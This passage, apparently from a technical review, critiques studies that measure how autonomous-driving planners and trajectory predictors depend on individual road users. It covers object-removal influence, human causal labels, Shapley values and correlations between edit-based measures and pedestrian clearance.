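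### The audit of SparseDrive

Guo and colleagues then applied their method to SparseDrive on 81 real frames from nuScenes. They removed 4,016 detected road users one at a time and measured how much each removal changed the plan. The averages mentioned earlier were 0.046 for relevant road users (relevance of at least 0.6) and 0.005 for irrelevant ones (relevance below 0.2).

This result is encouraging, but it tests the planner and the measure together. If influence had been just as high for irrelevant road users, the measure could have been faulty, or SparseDrive could really have relied on them. The planted shortcuts avoid this ambiguity because the evaluator knows what the measure should find.

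The strongest irrelevant road user in each frame had an average influence of 0.048, about the same as the average relevant one. Guo and colleagues conclude that SparseDrive sometimes relies as heavily on an irrelevant road user as on a relevant one. But this compares a maximum with a mean. Each frame had roughly 40 irrelevant road users and, on average, fewer than one relevant one, so the irrelevant group had many more chances to produce a high value.

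The expected maximum depends on how the individual values are distributed. If they followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.005, in which small values are common and large ones rare, the largest of 40 would average about 0.021. The measured 0.048 is more than twice that, which suggests that a few irrelevant road users have unusual influence. A fairer comparison would report how many irrelevant road users have more influence than the average relevant one, or compare the most influential of each kind in frames that have both. It would also need a noise floor, which Guo and colleagues don't report, because noise inflates the largest of many measured effects.

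A second comparison has a similar flaw, because the rule only flags road users with high influence, so their average was bound to be high. The 150 flagged road users had an average influence of 0.056, compared with 0.041 for 64 relevant ones, and Guo and colleagues take this difference as direct evidence of confusion inside the planner.

The rule can also flag a road user in a frame where SparseDrive barely reacts to anyone, because it divides each influence value by the largest in the frame. The most influential road user therefore always scores 1, even if removing it moved the plan by only a centimeter. If that road user's relevance is below 0.2, its flagging score is at least 0.8 and the rule flags it. Also requiring a minimum plan change in meters would prevent such flags.

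Filtering out the flagged road users raised SparseDrive's stability score from 0.887 to 0.896. Guo and colleagues could only use the flawed deletion test here, because nobody knows for certain which objects in a real frame are irrelevant. They describe the result as an upper limit.

### How people labeled the road users that matter

Human judgment can cover what a formula leaves out. Roelofs and colleagues hired people to label road users in the validation set of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic. The labelers watched 20-second recordings in a 3D view with camera images. They marked as causal every car, cyclist or pedestrian whose presence would influence a human driver in any way, including by what it was likely to do.

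Roelofs and colleagues mainly wanted to find road users they could safely delete, so they instructed labelers to mark a road user as causal when unsure. Five people labeled each scene, and a road user counted as causal if at least one of them marked it. All five agreed on most of the causal road users, but 24 percent were marked by only one labeler.

These labels are therefore better evidence that an unmarked road user is irrelevant than that a marked one is important. Anyone using them to test a measure could repeat the comparison with only the road users that at least three people marked, and see whether agreement improves.

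Labelers also didn't have to follow chains of influence. If the car was behind a queue of five vehicles, they were expected to mark only the one directly ahead, although the one at the front could make all the others brake. Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023) criticize this omission in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, and also object that labelers judged road users one by one, while the benchmark deletes them in groups. In their simulations of walking crowds, a person often changed course when more than two neighbors disappeared, even though none of those neighbors had mattered individually. A model that correctly predicts this change would appear to depend on irrelevant people.

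Simulation can show how much a neighbor affects someone's path without any labelers. Rahimi and colleagues reran each simulated crowd with one neighbor removed and recorded how far the person's path changed. They compared this true effect with the change in six models' predictions after the same removal. The models' average error was between 0.02 and 0.05 for neighbors with no real influence, and between 0.33 and 0.72 for those who influenced the person directly.

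They conclude that the models cope fairly well with irrelevant neighbors but underestimate the effect of important ones, especially those whose effect passes through another road user. The first claim is weak, because a model that ignored all neighbors would have no error for the irrelevant ones. The underestimates are more informative, but they concern how far a path moves, and a large movement is not always important for safety.

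### Comparing the labels with removal and Shapley values

Jost and colleagues used the Waymo labels to test the trajectory predictors MTR and EDA. They removed the causal road users from each scene, then separately removed the others, and measured the average absolute change in prediction error as a percentage of the original error.

| Model | Causal road users removed | Other road users removed |
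|---|---|---|
| MTR | 61.7% | 12.7% |
| EDA | 72.7% | 17.0% |

Removal agrees well with the labelers here, which is more notable because causal road users are a small minority. A good predictor should also do worse without them, because the recorded driver was reacting to road users that are now missing from the model's input. The agreement depends on the model, however. For MultiPath++, one of the older models that Roelofs and colleagues tested, the two figures were close, at 40.6 and 37.5 percent.

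Shapley values agree with the labels much less. Jost and colleagues counted how often each road user's value was helpful, meaning that including the road user made MTR's prediction more accurate. Causal road users were only slightly more likely to be helpful than chance would predict, and many made the predictions worse. The other road users were helpful about as often as chance would predict.

The two findings can both be true, because removal measures the combined effect of a whole group while the Shapley comparison counts only signs. Suppose a set of scenes contains ten causal road users. Two of them each reduce the error by 20 centimeters, and the other eight each raise or lower it by a centimeter at random. On average, six of the ten will be helpful, only one more than expected by chance. Removing the two important ones still raises the error considerably.

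For the same reason, random signs among the non-causal road users don't prove that MTR fails to recognize them as irrelevant, since a model that almost ignored them would give them tiny values with random signs. The sizes of the values are more worrying. Jost and colleagues grouped road users by how often their effect was helpful over five runs. The average value was above 4 for non-causal road users that were harmful every time, compared with about 0.5 in the other direction for causal road users that were helpful every time. So some irrelevant road users do have a considerable effect on MTR.

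Jost and colleagues also added a component that limits how much information about other road users reaches the predictor. The average value of the consistently helpful causal road users grew from about 0.5 to about 3, but the number of helpful ones didn't rise. An evaluator who looked only at whether values were positive or negative would have missed the change. Neither version of the comparison measures safety, because both the removal test and the Shapley values are based on prediction accuracy.

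### Where people and policies may reasonably differ

A policy can disagree with the labelers without being wrong, partly because the labelers saw more of each scene. They watched 20 seconds of traffic and marked anyone who mattered at any point, while the prediction models work with overlapping windows of about nine seconds. A cyclist who gets in the way near the end of the recording is therefore also labeled causal in an earlier window, where a model may have had no reason to react.

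People also mark hazards that haven't developed yet. Gupta and colleagues asked licensed drivers which vehicles and pedestrians they would watch if they had to take over the car at the end of a short video. This question suits a system that warns drivers, but a policy that replans several times a second may safely leave its plan unchanged until a hazard starts to move.

Gupta and colleagues counted an object as important if at least three people marked it, and excluded objects marked by exactly two. They tested how well several methods found the important objects. The table gives each method's average precision, which is 1 if the method ranks every important object above all the others.

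| Method | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Treat every object as important | 0.159 |
| Plan change after removing the object | 0.466 |
| Attention weights of PlanT | 0.572 |
| Collisions if a vehicle suddenly changed its motion | 0.621 |
| Closeness to the car | 0.630 |
| Removal and changed motion combined | 0.710 |

Ranking objects by distance matched human judgment better than removing them did. Distance still isn't a better measure of reliance, because it ignores the policy. The result shows that people were answering a different question. Adding sudden changes of motion improved the match, which suggests that much of the gap between human judgment and the removal results comes from potential hazards. Some of the gap also comes from the policy that Gupta and colleagues used to calculate the plan changes, which in one scene planned to slow down after they removed a truck.

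Redundancy is another harmless cause of disagreement. If two pedestrians block the road, people will mark both, but removing only one may not change how the policy drives. A policy might also react to something the labels leave out. For example, reacting to the brake lights of the first car in a queue is good driving, but the Waymo labelers weren't expected to mark that car.

Low overall agreement with human labels is therefore hard to interpret, and sorting the disagreements is more useful. If people marked a pedestrian and the plan didn't respond, the evaluator can check whether the plan comes too close to that pedestrian. If it does, the policy has a safety problem, and if it keeps its distance, people may have marked a hazard that needed no reaction yet. If the plan responded to someone nobody marked, the evaluator can check whether the response increased or reduced the clearance to everyone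 else in the scene.

### Predicting behavior in other scenes

A measure is also useful if it predicts what a policy will do in scenes where nobody has applied the measure. It should be tested on outcomes from those scenes, and it should predict them better than simpler methods that need no intervention.

Yang, Liu and colleagues tested their three statistics about the image regions that a planner depends on. The statistics had ranked a plan with a collision above one without in 77 percent of comparisons. The average stayed at 77 percent when they fitted the statistics on 80 percent of the scenes and tested them on the other 20 percent, over 20 random splits. It fell to 67 percent when they used a different method to find the important regions.

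Predictors based on the number and position of objects did worse, and adding them to the three statistics raised the scores only slightly. The statistics therefore contain more information than a count of objects. But the simpler predictors did not include the car's speed, which could affect both the risk of a collision and how strongly the plan responds to a missing image region.

The comparison by Ruolin Yang and colleagues addresses scene interventions more directly. Its outcome is how often a policy's plan stays at least 1.5 seconds away from reaching a pedestrian in NAVSIM's Singapore scenes where the car is moving. Among their edit-based measures, the best predictor of this outcome was specificity in Boston, which is how steady the plan stays when no reaction is needed.

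| Policy | Specificity in Boston | Plans that came too close in Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.87 | 13.4% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.85 | 19.5% |
| AutoVLA | 0.79 | 20.7% |
| LTF | 0.78 | 15.9% |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.66 | 22.0% |
| SimLingo | 0.37 | 56.1% |

Specificity has a rank correlation of 0.83 with keeping clear, compared with 0.81 for a plain collision rate from unedited frames. Yang and colleagues also counted close approaches in Boston without edits, and that count has a correlation of 0.77. With six policies and no ties, swapping two neighbors in a ranking changes the correlation by at least 0.06, so the difference between 0.83 and 0.81 is not meaningful.

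Six policies are also too few to establish that specificity predicts anything. A random ranking would reach a correlation of 0.83 or more about 3 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues had five measures, and the best of five independent random rankings would reach that level about 14 percent of the time. SimLingo comes last on both lists by a wide margin, and without it the correlation falls to 0.70. Several of the other policies are nearly tied. The percentages are consistent with a total of 82 scenes, which would mean that Alpamayo 1.5, AutoVLA and DiffusionDriveV2 came too close 16, 17 and 18 times. Yang and colleagues treat the correlations as descriptions of the rankings, not as statistical tests.

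Even if specificity reliably predicted keeping clear, that would not show that it measures safety-relevant reliance, because a policy that ignores all pedestrians has perfect specificity. Hazard sensitivity, which measures how much safer the plan gets when the policy sees the pedestrian, is much closer to measuring such reliance, but it appears to predict keeping clear less well. Its rank correlation with keeping clear is about 0.37, based on the published values for both cities, but the hazard sensitivity values are so close to zero that their order is mostly noise.

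The distance a policy plans to drive predicted how often it stayed clear of pedestrians almost as well as specificity did, with a correlation of −0.77. Policies that planned shorter drives stayed clear more often, which they could have done without detecting any pedestrians. This makes the overall rate of staying clear the wrong outcome for validating a measure of reliance. A better outcome is how much more often a policy stays clear when pedestrians are visible than when they are hidden, because a policy can't improve that difference just by driving less.
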